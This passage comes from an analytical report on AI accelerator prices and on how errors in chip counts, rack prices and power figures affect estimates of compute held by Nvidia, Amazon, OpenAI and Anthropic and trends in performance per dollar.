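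Nvidia's remarks about deliveries also suggest an undercount. In spring 2025 it said that the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, which is about 940,000 GPUs a quarter. Epoch AI's spending figures imply that Nvidia sold about 650,000 Blackwell GPUs in the second quarter of that year. The comparison is loose, since the cloud companies may have been installing racks they had bought months earlier.

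The two Nvidia errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI's Hopper and Blackwell counts total 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.6 million from Nvidia's figures.

The Trainium estimate went wrong for other reasons. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated that 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips existed, with a best guess of 2.5 million. They believed that two Amazon data centres built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million of the chips, and assumed that this was about half the total.

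The calculation did not use the price of a Trainium2, but both of its assumptions were inaccurate. Epoch AI later estimated that the two sites held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, or 74% of Amazon's total of 1.4 million. Correcting only the number of chips at the sites would have lowered the estimate to about 2.1 million, so the assumption about their share caused more of the error.

You et al. had better evidence available, a Morgan Stanley estimate from factory capacity that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025. They dismissed the estimate as too low, but Epoch AI now puts 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million.

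The Trainium error is much larger than the Blackwell error in percentage terms, but it affects the world total less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The 1.1 million extra Trainium2 chips amount to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, while the 460,000 missing Blackwell GPUs amount to nearly 1.2 million, or 8%.

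### Formulas that start from a chip price

Other researchers need prices to estimate what a cluster cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Its cost formula starts with the number of chips and the price per chip, adds server and network overheads, and subtracts a 15% discount.

Adding a server markup to the GPU price and then subtracting a discount works for chips such as the H100, whose price doesn't include the server. It overstates the cost of a GB200 rack, whose price already includes the server parts and, for a hyperscaler, the discount. SemiAnalysis's 2023 figures put an H100 server at 1.38 times the price of its eight GPUs. Multiplying a rack price by 1.38 and then taking off 15% gives a figure 18% too high. The result can look believable because the discount offsets part of the error. For example, $43,000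 per GPU becomes about $51,000, which is still below the $54,000 that a GB200 GPU costs with its network and storage. Only the network overhead should be added to a rack price.

The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues also project that, if their trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. That is $100,000 per chip, and Morgan Stanley's estimate for a Vera Rubin rack in 2026 is already higher per chip. The 2030 system would cost $22 billion per gigawatt, about the same as Colossus. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks costs $32.3 billion, and at that price 9 gigawatts would cost about $290 billion.

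GATE, an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses $30,000 as the price of an H100. That is 17% above Epoch AI's 2025 average of $25,600 for the chip alone, so a budget would buy 17% more chips at the lower price. But a forecast of how much computing a data-centre budget will buy needs the price of a working GPU, including its share of the server, network and storage. That was $31,250 in August 2025, so GATE's figure is about right for this purpose.

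For Google's TPUs, Cottier and colleagues used production costs, which are much lower than the price Google pays. A cluster of 100,000 seventh-generation chips comes to $500 million at production cost and $1.2 billion at Google's price. Google's accounts would show the larger number, but the smaller one is closer to the resources used to make the chips.

### When the limit is money and when it is power

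A developer can install only as many racks as it can both pay for and power:

racks = the smaller of (budget / price per rack) and (site power / site power per rack)

The table works out both sides for Vera Rubin. For the gigawatt it uses Bernstein's count of about 3,550 racks.

| Price per rack | Racks for $10 billion | GPUs for $10 billion | Racks in a gigawatt | Cost of those racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
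| $5 million | 2,000 | 144,000 | 3,550 | $17.8 billion |
| $6 million | 1,667 | 120,000 | 3,550 | $21.3 billion |
| $7.8 million | 1,282 | 92,000 | 3,550 | $27.7 billion |
| $9.1 million | 1,099 | 79,000 | 3,550 | $32.3 billion |

The choice of price changes the amount of computing a fixed budget buys by a factor of 1.8. When power is the limit, price affects only the total cost, and the forecast needs a good figure for power per rack instead. The published power figures are not much more reliable than the prices, since Nvidia's plan fits 1.7 times as many racks into a gigawatt as Supermicro's.

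The price of a rack can also determine whether money or power limits how many a developer can install. A 500-megawatt site can power about 1,780 Vera Rubin racks. If the developer has $10 billion to spend on racks, power is the limit below about $5.6 million a rack, and a lower price saves money without adding GPUs. Above that price, money is the limit, and every increase means fewer GPUs. Most price estimates for Vera Rubin are above $5.6 million a rack.

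Forecasts based on a supplier's revenue need accurate prices even when buyers' budgets don't limit sales. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it can make, a price rise increases its revenue without adding any chips. If more expensive memory raised the price of a rack from $7.8 million to $9.1 million, revenue per rack would rise by 17%. A forecaster who divided the new revenue by the old price would count 17% more racks than Nvidia had shipped. Such estimates are risky for 2026 because memory prices rose from one quarter to the next.

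### Checking money against power

A forecaster who knows both a company's spending and its power use can estimate its compute from each and compare the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for OpenAI, which disclosed using 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert power into computing, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. The mix matters because a megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200 GPUs to equal about 1,210 H100s. This calculation uses no prices. The other method divides OpenAI's estimated rate of cloud spending at the end of each year by the hourly price of a GPU. That rate is estimated from its annual cloud spending, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

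| OpenAI's computing, in H100-equivalents | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The spending and power estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. For 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher, though the ranges overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI's fleet was growing so quickly that a yearly spending total is a poor guide to how much computing the company had on 31 December.

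The two routes agree less well for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI. OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity, or Anthropic may have added most of it late in the year. Anthropic also uses many Trainium and TPU chips, which probably cost less to rent than Nvidia's, so dividing its spending by an Nvidia rental price could badly undercount its fleet.

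Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024, for which no power figure exists, depends directly on price. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at a yearly rate of $3.58 billion and the price at $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour, which gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. Raising only the price from $1.50 to $2.50 lowers the result from about 272,000 to 163,000.

### What a dollar buys over time

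Long-range forecasts depend on how quickly prices fall relative to performance. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of all chips sold and divides it by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation.

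Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, spending on AI chips rose by 56% and performance per dollar by 81%, so the amount of computing power sold rose 2.8-fold. More than half of that growth came from the gain in performance per dollar.

The 90% interval reflects how much the quarterly figures scatter around the trend. It doesn't account for an error in the price or speed used for a whole generation of chips, and either error could move the result by several points.

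Epoch AI's score for the GB300 makes sense only if Epoch AI counted the chip at its 4-bit speed, which gives 50% more TPP than its 8-bit speed. With the GB300 counted at 8 bits, the same trend fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives growth of about 40% a year.

An error in Blackwell's price would have the opposite effect. If Nvidia's count of 3 million is right and the average Blackwell GPU cost 15% less than Epoch AI assumes, the same calculation gives about 57% a year.

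Epoch AI lists further limits. It uses a single price for each chip, except the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts and differences between buyers. It prices TPUs and Trainiums at procurement cost, which overstates their value to an outside customer. It also counts chips when they are sold, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Peak speed is a poor guide to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works on long tasks as an agent. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by this index the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. A GB300 had eight times the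 capacity of an H200. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output, so the index is also an upper limit. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for training.

The trend ends in 2025, before the price rises of 2026, and it covers chips, not racks. The next table shows why these limits matter for Vera Rubin. It uses 60,000 TPP for the GB300, as Epoch AI appears to, and 140,000 for Rubin. The higher Rubin chip prices assume that Nvidia passes on the memory costs Bernstein forecasts, first without its usual margin and then with it.

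| Price used | GB300, per GPU | Vera Rubin, per GPU | Vera Rubin's gain in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, Morgan Stanley's Rubin price | $43,000 | $55,000 | 1.8 times |
| Chip, added memory cost passed on | $43,000 | $65,500 | 1.5 times |
| Chip, memory cost passed on with margin | $43,000 | $97,000 | none |
| Complete rack, Morgan Stanley | $56,000 | $108,000 | 1.2 times |
| Complete rack, Bernstein's Vera Rubin price | $56,000 | $126,000 | none |

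At $55,000, Rubin would keep the chip trend going if it made up about 60% of spending. To stay on the 49% path, chips bought at the end of 2026 would need to offer about 3.5 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Rubin would offer 4.2 times and the GB300 offers 2.3 times. In the quarter to 25 October, Rubin made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

A buyer of complete racks would see much less improvement, because most of the memory and storage that became expensive in 2026 is outside the GPU. The gain is also small for running models. A Rubin GPU scores about 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on Epoch AI's index, but a Vera Rubin rack costs almost twice as much as a GB300 rack, so inference capacity per dollar rises by only 13% at Morgan Stanley's prices. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, it is more relevant to measure the GB300 at 8 bits, which would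 make the gains in the table 50% larger.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If spending on racks keeps growing 2.1-fold a year, a 20% yearly gain in performance per dollar would be just enough to keep computing growing at its current rate. With no gain, computing would grow only as fast as spending.
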